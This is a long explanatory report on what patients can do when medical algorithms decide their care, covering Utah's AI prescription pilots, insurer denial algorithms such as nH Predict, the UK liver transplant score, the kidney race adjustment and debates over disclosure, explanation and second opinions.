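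The state has since tightened the first test. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase, and the office must approve the move. This is a substantial improvement. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake in 1 renewal in 100. The chance of seeing no such mistake in a group's 250 renewals is about 8%. If all the groups shared the 250 and only 10 were for blood thinners, the chance of seeing no such mistake among the blood thinners would be about 90%.

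In the last phase, the chance that a physician will check a patient's wrong renewal is at most 10%. If the software made 20 such mistakes in a month, a 5% sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. Sampling is therefore better for discovering problems with the software than for protecting the patients it has already harmed. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, makes a similar criticism in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

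### The medical board's demand for suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a doctor renewing a prescription has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects have appeared and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

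The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that the software had to ask about the same things a doctor would. They added that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the programme at any time. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and criticised it for acting outside a public meeting.

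The state had a good answer about the programme's current safety but a weaker one about the later phases, because a physician's approval of every renewal now does not justify a plan to stop requiring it. The board's argument also has limits. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the right comparison may be with a doctor who clicks "approve" between appointments.

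The dispute changed how Utah runs these trials. The office and the board set up a joint working group, and the state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

### Doctronic's first five months

The company's early results, which Fierce Healthcare summarises, cover the phase in which physicians checked every case. The software proposed renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those proposals. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

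Out of 100 requests, the software would propose renewing 72. The first physician would agree with about 66 of those and want more information on the other 6 or so, which a second physician would then review. One or both physicians accepted 97% of the proposed renewals, leaving about 2 of the 72 that neither would have approved on the information available. In the second phase, those renewals would reach the pharmacy before anyone checked them.

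The 97% also makes the software look better than the 91% does, because the second physician examined only disputed cases and so could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. If the first physician had accepted a bad renewal through automation bias, nobody would have caught it. Both physicians also relied on the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a side effect that its questions didn't cover.

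The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

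Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would spare some patients a needless delay. But physicians agreed with 69% of the system's escalations, and with a looser threshold the system might also approve some of those renewals. A patient's preference between a delay and a risky renewal wouldn't affect where the company set the threshold.

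### What Utah patients can demand

On paper, a patient in the Doctronic pilot has a stronger right to a human than Ruth has in any of the places considered so far. The agreement requires the company to tell the patient about the programme and get her consent. It also lets her request a physician's review at any point in the renewal process, and the app must show this option clearly throughout. According to the office's FAQ, she needn't give a reason for the request, and patients in every active pilot can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour. She can also complain directly to the state.

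Under this arrangement, patients can refuse the algorithm and request human review. It also provides an alternative, which rights to refuse usually do not. It is practical partly because the task is narrow: a physician can review a request for blood pressure tablets quickly, whereas an oncologist needs much longer to work through a decision about chemotherapy.

But this right has weaknesses. The physician works for or with the company, so the second opinion isn't independent. The right also comes from an agreement between the state and Doctronic, which either can end at any time. If the company ignored a patient's request, the state could penalise it, but it is unclear whether she could enforce the agreement herself. She also has to suspect a problem before she will think to ask. A doctor who sees her for a renewal might notice a problem that she hasn't, and Stanford Law School's *Utah's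 Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) warns that automatic renewals could remove this opportunity for preventive care.

The Stanford summary also criticised Doctronic's terms of service for disclaiming liability. The 2025 agreement preserves patients' existing legal remedies. The office's FAQ now goes further, stating that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or hold malpractice cover for AI.

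### First-time prescriptions from Nolla Health

In October 2026 Utah moved from automated prescription renewals to new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app scores a patient's acne from photographs of her face, considers her medical history and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay (2026). A clinician's name appears on the prescription, although no clinician writes it.

Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. For the next 400 patients, they review prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them, and from then on they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's account of the agreement, specifies two physicians for each advance review. To move to the next stage, Nolla's decisions must match the physicians' in at least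 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that should prevent the app from prescribing.

Requiring the app to miss no hard stops is a strict test only if enough patients have one. If only five of the first 100 patients do, an app that overlooks such conditions 20% of the time would still catch all five about a third of the time. Nolla needs the state's approval to advance, so the state can refuse when there is so little evidence.

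Patients can message a physician in the app at any time. They may need to do this less often than cancer patients would, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who dislikes them can stop using the cream. The licensing board gave input before this pilot began, and a physician it chooses will oversee the reviews. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards for doctors.

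Utah approved two other pilots at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will assess pelvic floor problems and plan exercises for them. In both pilots, clinicians will check the software's work at first and be less involved later.

### Bills for and against autonomous care

Some legislators want to make arrangements like Utah's permanent. In March 2026 an Iowa House bill, HSB 766, proposed licences for AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that a lobbyist for the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that autonomous AI could help areas with too few doctors. A group of independent physicians opposed the bill because they wanted a trained person to act as a safety check.

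The Iowa bill drew on model legislation from the Cicero Institute, a think tank. The institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would create a board to license medical AI and require a two-thirds vote for any rule restricting what the AI may do. Patients would have a "Right to Know" when AI is treating them, and would have to acknowledge this before an autonomous system could treat them. The institute's later *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) keeps these features. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft from ALEC, a conservative organisation of state legislators, would likewise recognise autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider.

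An acknowledgement lets a patient decline, but she may have few alternatives where doctors are scarce, which is also where the argument for autonomous AI is strongest. Utah's guarantee of a human physician would help her more there than the right to know. AB 1979 avoids the problem by forbidding AI to practise independently, but patients then lose any access to care that such systems might have provided.

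Congress has not settled whether patients can object to an algorithm's treatment decision. In autumn 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a draft called the PATIENT AI Act. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that it would divide responsibility for medical AI between the FDA and the office that oversees health information technology, let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, and create a way to pay for AI tools. The article mentions no right for patients to refuse AI, contest its recommendation or ask for a person. The draft could still help patients by subjecting risky tools to closer scrutiny.

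Federal action could also weaken the state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge state AI rules they considered too burdensome, and Mondaq reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill in March 2026 to write that policy into law. If Congress overrode state rules on medical AI without replacing them, a patient in Texas could lose her right to be told about the AI, though she could still refuse treatment.

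## What can a patient do when an algorithm withholds treatment?

Suppose instead that Ruth's record leaves out the cancer her surgeon found in two lymph nodes. The software puts her risk of recurrence at 5% when it should be 20%, and advises against chemotherapy. Marta can stop her chemotherapy by saying no, even if everyone thinks she is mistaken, but Ruth can't give herself chemotherapy. An oncologist has to prescribe it, a hospital has to provide it and, in the United States, an insurer usually has to pay.

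The right to refuse doesn't help Ruth, because she has no treatment to refuse. If she refuses the use of the software, she will still go without chemotherapy until somebody decides she should have it. She needs a review by a person who can order or pay for the treatment. She could also try another hospital, but she would still have to ask someone there for it.

A woman who is offered chemotherapy hears about it at an appointment. But if the software rates her risk as low, her oncologist may not mention chemotherapy, and she may never learn that there was a decision to review. Even if she gets a review, it might not get her the treatment.

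### Insurers and prior authorisation

American insurers often refuse to pay for a treatment unless the doctor gets their approval first, a requirement called prior authorisation. It applies to almost everyone in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Chemotherapy is among the services that most commonly need it, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF.

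A patient who is denied coverage can still get the treatment by paying for it, but few can afford to. Even a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving the hospital, cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023.

Since 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to answer standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and to justify any denial (Advisory Board, 2026). The patient or her doctor can appeal a denial to the insurer. If the insurer upholds it, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

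### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about an insurer's algorithm concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care that the patients' insurance agreements covered, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). In their complaint, they also claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed.

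UnitedHealth denies that its nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum describes the tool as a guide that helps the company tell families and carers what assistance a patient may need. The spokesperson says coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

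That could be formally true even if the algorithm effectively determined the decisions. The news outlet STAT reported that managers had told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If staff followed that target, they had almost no freedom to disagree with the algorithm, even though a person made each decision.

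The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota hasn't decided whether any of this happened. In February 2025 it dismissed some claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, which may show how staff used the predictions. By August the two sides were arguing over a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The patients want part of their premiums back, and UnitedHealth wants to invoke a rule that stops courts from second-guessing rates filed with a regulator. The case is still a proposed class action, and the court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) allowed work with trial experts to run until April 2027.

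A lawsuit can compensate these families but can't provide the care, because someone who needs a nursing home this week can't wait for a court to rule.

### Laws that require a clinician to deny

Several states now forbid insurers to leave denials to software. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health plans from basing decisions about medical necessity solely on AI and requires a clinician to review them, Mondaq reports. The tool must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about a group of similar patients. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent judgement and can't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

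These state laws generally don't protect people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. Federal rules already require a suitably qualified professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. In 2024, Medicare's administrators told insurers that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending someone's post-hospital care.

The Doctors Not AI Act was introduced in the House of Representatives in September 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would require a licensed clinician with relevant expertise to assess a case independently before an insurer could deny it. The insurer would also have to tell the patient whether AI had contributed to the decision.

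All these rules let software approve treatment more freely than deny it. This is sensible because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can keep the patient from recovering. The extra work also seems manageable. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each, that would take about 683,000 hours, or roughly 340 people working full time, for a programme with 33 million members. But requiring a clinician to make the denial achieves little if the clinician merely signs what the software decided.

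### What the appeal figures show

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the latest figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard prior authorization requests, and 67% of the appeals against those denials succeeded. The insurers didn't have to publish how many denials were appealed, so the latest overall appeal rate is from 2024, when patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials.

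In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers overall denied 7.7% of requests and reversed, at least in part, 80.7% of the denials that people appealed. The 2025 denial rate of 12% isn't directly comparable with the 2024 rate, because the 2025 figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by each insurer's membership rather than by its number of requests.

For every 1,000 denials in 2024, there were about 115 appeals, of which about 93 succeeded. Although about four in five appeals succeeded, they changed fewer than one denial in ten because the other 885 denials went unchallenged. KFF describes the process as complicated and time-consuming, and many of the people who would have to go through it are seriously ill.

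Patients don't appeal at random, so the share of appeals that succeed can be much higher than the share of denials that are wrong. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, and patients appealed 93 of those and 22 of the 700 that were right. If every appeal had the correct result, 81% would succeed, although only 30% of the denials were wrong, because patients and doctors were good at choosing which denials to challenge. The success rate therefore doesn't show that four in five denials are wrong. The nH Predict complaint makes the same unsupported inference from its 90% figure.

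The appeal figures put the share of denials that were wrong anywhere from about 9%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to about 98%, if every unchallenged denial was wrong. Even that range depends on appeals always reaching the right result, which isn't certain. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the necessary paperwork.

Estimating the error rate requires examining a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The federal health department's inspector general did this with 250 denials from a week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the success rate of appeals, which shows how misleading that rate can be as an estimate of errors. The sample is too old to show how often insurers are wrong now, and none of these figures separates denials that involved AI from those that didn't.

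The inspector general has since published figures for care after hospital, the kind at issue in the nH Predict case. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises them:

| Type of care | Requests that insurers denied | Denials that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
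| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

KFF thinks the 95% figure for skilled nursing facilities raises the question of whether insurers routinely deny this care wrongly. It also suggests that insurers may give in before an independent reviewer can overrule them, because being overruled lowers their public quality ratings. Giving in costs insurers little when few people appeal.

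Even a successful appeal doesn't restore the lost time. The initial denial delayed care by five or six days on average, and many patients had to pay towards the extra days in hospital.

### The liver score

An insurer can reverse a denial without taking treatment from another patient. But there aren't enough donated livers for everyone who needs one, so moving one patient up the waiting list moves others down. In March 2025 the UK list had 781 people on it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages it.

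Since 2018 an algorithm has ranked most adults waiting for livers donated after brain death. It calculates each patient's Transplant Benefit Score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the patient's estimated survival over five years with the donor's liver, minus their estimated survival over the same period on the waiting list. The hospital with the highest-scoring patient gets the first offer of the liver for that patient.

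The five-year limit can put an older patient ahead of a younger one who would gain more years from a transplant. In an invented example, a 35-year-old would live two years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 years with. The transplant would give the younger patient 28 extra years and the older patient 11. But the algorithm counts only the first five years of survival, so it calculates a gain of three years for the younger patient and four for the older patient, who gets the liver.

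Researchers found the same pattern when they applied the formula to patients assessed in Edinburgh. The formula predicted that patients aged 60 and over would typically survive 263 days without a transplant, compared with 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, the predictions were almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The older group's median score was therefore nearly twice the younger group's, although their liver disease was no more severe by the usual measures.

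BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports the effect on waiting times. Before the algorithm, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than those over 60. The difference later grew to 156 days. (It is this difference that roughly quadrupled, not the whole wait.)

The scheme's defenders argue that it saves lives by giving livers to the people likely to die soonest. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Later results are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on when they joined the list, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining, compared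 with 10% to 11% before the scheme.

Putting the most urgent patients first is a reasonable policy, but the score's name suggests a somewhat different one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that predicted survival after a transplant hardly varies between patients when the algorithm counts only the first five years. The score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a transplant. As with the cost algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied, the prediction target was a poor substitute for what the system was meant to achieve.

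### What one liver patient could see

Sarah Meredith, who needed a new liver because of a complication of cystic fibrosis, joined the transplant list in 2021 and was still waiting two years later, at 31. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she discovered by accident that the algorithm existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Her doctors couldn't override the score, and there was no process for appealing it.

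Her own wait couldn't have shown her that the score disadvantaged younger people, because she might have been waiting due to her blood group, her size or bad luck. Suppose individual waits typically differ from the average by 200 days. One patient couldn't then detect a gap of 156 days between age groups from her own wait. But comparing 200 younger patients with 200 older ones would make the gap obvious, because the uncertainty in the difference between their averages would be only about 20 days.

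Meredith eventually saw the problem by using an online calculator that the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team had built. The calculator lets patients do a small audit of the algorithm by entering a different age and seeing how the score changes. She could do this only because researchers had already worked out how to reproduce the score.

A second fault was even harder to see. The algorithm predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so it rarely offered cancer patients livers during its first three years. The developers had used separate models for patients with and without cancer, and each looked reasonable by itself. A patient with cancer could not have found the fault by checking her record for errors. Narayanan and colleagues explain that it appeared only when researchers ran a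 simulated population through both models.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the calculations in October 2022 to address the problem for cancer patients. The age effect has lasted longer, although a patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, before the scheme began. In April 2025 seven patient organisations again asked for a review of how the score treats age and for a clear explanation of the calculation, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). (PSC Support is a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood.)

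A formal review has since recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable and introduce a score calculator and an appeals process. PSC Support's *NLOS* welcomed the calculator and appeals process in September 2025, arguing that patients need to see their scores before they can make use of an appeal. The charity was also alarmed that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. In late 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant was still deciding which changes to make and how.

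### The correction to kidney waiting times

The American kidney transplant system went further and restored waiting time that patients had lost. Doctors use a formula to estimate how well someone's kidneys work from a blood test. An adult can start collecting waiting time once the estimate falls to 20, roughly a fifth of normal, or once dialysis begins. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney.

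For years, the standard formulas raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, one of them by about 16%. The researchers who developed the formulas had found that Black participants tended to have higher levels of creatinine, the waste product the test measures, than other participants with the same kidney function. But the adjustment applied the group's average to everyone recorded as Black, whether or not it fit them.

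Suppose a Black woman's result was 18 without the adjustment and 20.9 with it, so she didn't qualify. She would have to wait until her unadjusted result fell to about 17.2. If it fell by two points a year, she would start collecting waiting time more than 16 months later than a white woman with the same blood test result, age and rate of decline.

The adjustment wasn't secret, and some laboratories printed both results, so a patient might have noticed that her race changed her number. But she couldn't tell from the report which number was more accurate for her, or how many other people the formula had delayed. She also had no denial to appeal, because nobody notifies patients that they haven't qualified yet.

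In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. The national transplant network then required hospitals to stop using the race adjustment for the waiting list. It also gave them a year from January 2023 to search their lists for Black patients whom the old formula had delayed, notify them and apply to restore their lost waiting time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received credit for extra waiting time, averaging two years. One of them, Jazmin Evans, learned from her hospital that she should have joined the list in 2015 instead of 2019.

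None of these patients had to discover the fault or prove that the formula was biased. But hospitals had to find old blood tests showing that a patient would have qualified earlier, so the correction worked less well for people who had rarely seen a doctor. It also came too late for anyone who had died waiting, and it missed people who had never reached the list.

The new formula has errors too. In its developers' tests, it tended to slightly underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in other patients. Adopting it was partly a judgement about which errors were more acceptable, and no patient could have settled that question by appealing her own result.

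### Objections and audits

An individual appeal is a poor way to correct a rule that disadvantages a whole group. If one young patient persuaded a panel to ignore the five-year limit, she would move ahead of other young patients with the same complaint. If they all appealed and won, the panel would in effect have rewritten the score one case at a time. It would be fairer to change the score for everyone, and to give a say to the older patients who would then wait longer.

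An audit only helps if someone acts on it. NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring found that the age mix of people receiving livers from donors after brain death had changed significantly, while the median age of adults joining the list had hardly changed. The scheme kept the five-year limit. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. He was right, but the decision to stop counting at five years also favoured one group over another.

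Audits can also miss mistakes that affect only one person, such as the lymph nodes missing from Ruth's record. She, or an oncologist who reads the surgeon's report, would have to notice the omission.

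## How would a patient's objection be handled in practice?

Ruth's first infusion is two weeks away. As in the original version of her case, the software read from her record that her tumour was 32 millimetres across, when it measured 23, and recommended chemotherapy. Her oncologist has seen the recommendation and agrees with it. Ruth doesn't know that software played any part, so she can't yet contest its recommendation.

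### Does her oncologist have to mention the software?

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors do nothing wrong by not telling patients that they use machine learning. Many ethicists think doctors must tell them, and some call silence a form of deceit. Hatherley's claim covers only software that advises a clinician and doesn't change after its release, and he leaves open whether telling patients might still be wise.

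One argument for a duty to disclose is that software can be biased, or can fail on patients unlike those in its training data, so patients should decide whether to accept the risk. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix a system with serious faults or stop using it, and that asking patients to accept the faults shifts the responsibility onto them. He also sees a double standard, because nobody expects doctors to disclose their own biases to patients.

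Another argument starts from Ploug and Holm's right to refuse AI, which a patient can't exercise over software she has never heard of. Hatherley thinks that right is far too broad. Patients have no right to refuse managed care, the American arrangement in which insurers control costs by managing treatment, but they would if rational worries about society were enough to justify refusal.

Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that the use of AI is material to consent if knowing about it would change many patients' decisions. Hatherley answers that patients' preferences can't determine what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their minds on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor wouldn't have to tell them.

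The last argument is that software has built-in values, such as the 15% threshold that doesn't suit Marta. Hatherley points out that textbooks and doctors' own habits contain values too. He sees little threat to a patient's autonomy if the oncologist knows what the software favours and discusses the choice with her properly.

Hatherley is most convincing about risk. Telling Ruth that nobody has tested the software on women like her doesn't make it safer for her. He also worries that hospitals could use disclosure to avoid blame, by claiming that a patient who knew about the software had accepted its faults. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, are also wary of treating every problem with medical AI as a matter of patient choice, and want to separate autonomy from the duties to benefit patients and treat them fairly. Hatherley's reply about values is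 weaker, because it assumes that the oncologist knows the threshold. Nobody has told Marta's oncologist about the 15% cut-off, so the oncologist can't correct for it.

Ruth's problem doesn't fit any of the four arguments well. Her hospital may have tested the software thoroughly and her oncologist may use it sensibly, but the software still has the wrong tumour size. Ploug and Holm want doctors to disclose AI advice because patients can't contest advice they don't know about, and Hatherley doesn't answer that argument directly. He could say that Ruth needs to know the tumour size, not that AI was involved. If her oncologist said, "I'm recommending chemotherapy partly because your tumour was 32 millimetres," she could correct the figure.

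That would probably catch more mistakes than a general notice about AI. But Ruth also has a reason to know where the 20% came from. Most patients would assume that a doctor who recommends chemotherapy has read the pathology report, but a patient who knows that software calculated the risk may think to ask whether anyone has read it.

The practical objection to disclosure is the number of tools hospitals use. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors don't usually discuss electrocardiogram readers or risk calculators with patients, though these affect treatment. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports that they think disclosing every tool would be impractical and might overwhelm patients and erode their trust. But secrecy can erode trust too. Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing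 AI Transparency*, warn that patients may see it as disrespectful or self-interested.

The breast cancer software is one of the clearer cases for telling the patient, because a mistake could seriously harm her and she has time to do something about it. The case is much weaker for software that tidies her oncologist's notes, unless it changes a figure in them. The law professor Sara Gerke, in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), similarly favours "proportionate transparency", although she thinks American consent law mostly doesn't require doctors to disclose AI. A legislature could also require disclosure simply because most people want it, even if Hatherley is right that doctors do nothing wrong by not disclosing AI.

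Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says in one sentence that AI will assist and that a human remains responsible. A plain-language label then gives the system's purpose and limits, including any groups for whom it works less well, and links to more detail. The patient explains in her own words what the AI does, and the clinician offers a review without AI, with no penalty for choosing it.

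Nobody has tested the whole procedure. At 90 seconds per patient, it would take an hour for every 40 patients. That is a lot for a busy clinic, though 90 seconds is not much time to spend on a decision about chemotherapy. The label would be the same for every patient, so Ruth could understand it perfectly without learning that the software used 32 millimetres as the size of her tumour.

### What could she ask?

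Ploug and Holm give sample questions for each of the four things they think patients should be able to contest. The table shows these questions adapted to Ruth's case.

| What she contests | A question for her oncologist | An answer that should lead to a review |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which facts about me did the software use, and where did they come from? | It used a tumour size of 32 millimetres, which a clerk copied from a letter. |
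| Bias | Has anyone tested it on women of my age and background? | The developers tested it, but had very few patients like you. |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and what would change its advice? | A tumour smaller than 25 millimetres would change the advice. |
| Division of labour | Who read my pathology report, and what did you think before you saw the result? | I relied on the software's summary. |

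Ploug and Holm base these challenges on different interests. A patient may contest the data to protect her privacy and her health, and she may contest bias because she has a right to protect herself against discrimination. She may contest performance and the division of labour because she has a right to protect herself from harm.

Her oncologist won't know all the answers, so Ploug and Holm would require developers and hospitals to have them ready. Hospitals would also have to train staff to help a patient work out whether she has grounds to object. This costs money, but it doesn't make the software less accurate, because nobody has to replace a complicated model with one a person could follow step by step.

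If the general answers suggest bias, Ploug and Holm would let the patient ask for a test on her own case. For example, the hospital could change the ethnicity in her record and see whether the prediction changes. This test would expose a model that uses ethnicity unfairly, but not one that ignores ethnicity and predicts poorly for Ruth because the developers had data on few patients like her.

Ruth doesn't have to ask any of these questions. In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making* (2024), Holm and Ploug use the example of a car mechanic. Most drivers leave the car in the morning and collect it in the evening without asking about the repair, but the mechanic should still explain it to a driver who asks. Holm and Ploug likewise treat explanation and contestation as options that a patient may ignore.

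Marta's objection is harder to categorize because she objects to the software's threshold. She needs to ask a fifth question: how much benefit must chemotherapy offer before the software recommends it? Ploug and Holm's thirteen items include the alternatives and their probabilities, but she couldn't learn from those how heavily the software weighs nerve damage. They wrote the list mainly for diagnosis, where a patient's priorities matter less.

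### Why an explanation may not answer her question

Engineers have several ways to explain what complicated models do. One widely used method, LIME, changes the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the pattern. Other methods colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. Ploug and Holm argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025) that these methods often don't address what the patient asked.

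They distinguish between patients who are unsure, surprised or suspicious. If Ruth is unsure, she needs to know how accurate the software is and why her oncologist relied on it. If she is surprised, perhaps because a neighbour with a similar tumour didn't need chemotherapy, she needs to know why her case is different. A doctor can usually compare the two options, but AI systems often can't explain why they rejected the alternative. If she suspects that the manufacturer profits when more women have chemotherapy, a list of the inputs that most affected the recommendation won't help.

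Patients also get an explanation that has been simplified twice, first by the explanation method, which reduces the model to something a clinician can read, and then by the clinician, who puts it in terms the patient can follow. Either step may remove an important detail. For example, a heat map can show that the software relied on one corner of a scan without showing what it found there.

Ploug and Holm go too far when they say that current methods explain how a system works in general but not why it reached a particular result. LIME examines a particular output, and Li and colleagues describe a study in which it highlighted the tumour in individual images of the eye. If a similar explanation listed "tumour size, 32 millimetres" among the main reasons for Ruth's result, she would see the mistake. With a simple calculator such as PREDICT, her oncologist could also enter 23 instead and show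 her the difference.

But an explanation of the model cannot show whether the measurement is correct, because the model has no way to check it. The explanation also cannot show whether a 15% threshold is right for Marta.

Holm and Ploug also reject the idea that an explanation succeeds if the patient trusts the result. The best explanation for Ruth makes her trust her result less. A doctor who judged explanations by the patient's trust could mention a system's reassuring features and leave out the worrying ones.

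### Who should review the decision?

After hearing the tumour size, Ruth asks for a review. Ploug and Holm think she should have a right to a second opinion, which the health service would have to arrange, not merely allow. They argue that AI will inevitably harm some patients, that patients have a right to protect themselves, and that a second opinion protects them better than refusing AI, because refusal leaves the error in place.

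Doctors make mistakes too, so Ploug and Holm need a reason for a right that applies specifically to AI. One reason is that a patient can ask a doctor to think again, but a locked model, which no longer learns, will repeat its mistakes when given the same data. The argument is stronger for fully automated systems than for Ruth's case, because she can still ask her oncologist to think again. It also doesn't fully apply to language models, which can answer the same question differently each time, though a different answer from the same model is hardly an independent opinion.

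Under the proposal, the second opinion could come from a doctor or another AI system. A second oncologist can ask Ruth what she is afraid of, phone the laboratory and explain the conclusion. But an oncologist from the same hospital might share the first one's habits or defer to a colleague. Someone from another hospital would be more independent but would take longer.

Another AI system could respond within minutes and might cost much less, but it would have to be independent of the first. Suppose each system is wrong in 5% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 2.5 of 1,000 cases. If the second system repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong in 25 of 1,000. Systems trained on similar records may well share mistakes, and Ploug and Holm acknowledge that nobody has yet settled what makes one system independent enough of another.

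Making the models independent also isn't enough. If both systems take the tumour size from Ruth's record, both will use 32 millimetres, which doesn't match the original pathology report. A system that read that report could find the discrepancy, perhaps faster than a person. And if two systems disagree because one has a higher threshold, someone still has to ask the patient which threshold suits her.

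A panel can combine different kinds of expertise. In many hospitals, surgeons, oncologists, pathologists and radiologists already meet to discuss cancer patients. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, make unrelated mistakes and decide by majority, the panel will be right about 90% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, for example because they rely on the same summary, the panel will do no better than one reviewer. It also takes three people's time. A panel therefore seems most useful when the evidence is hard to interpret, and wasteful when the patient only wants a measurement checked.

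The best choice for Ruth would be a second oncologist who has the original report. Ploug and Holm suggest letting patients choose between a person and an AI system for now, though they think evidence might eventually justify offering only the AI. If that happened, the hospital would still need someone to discuss priorities with patients.

### How often do second opinions change the plan?

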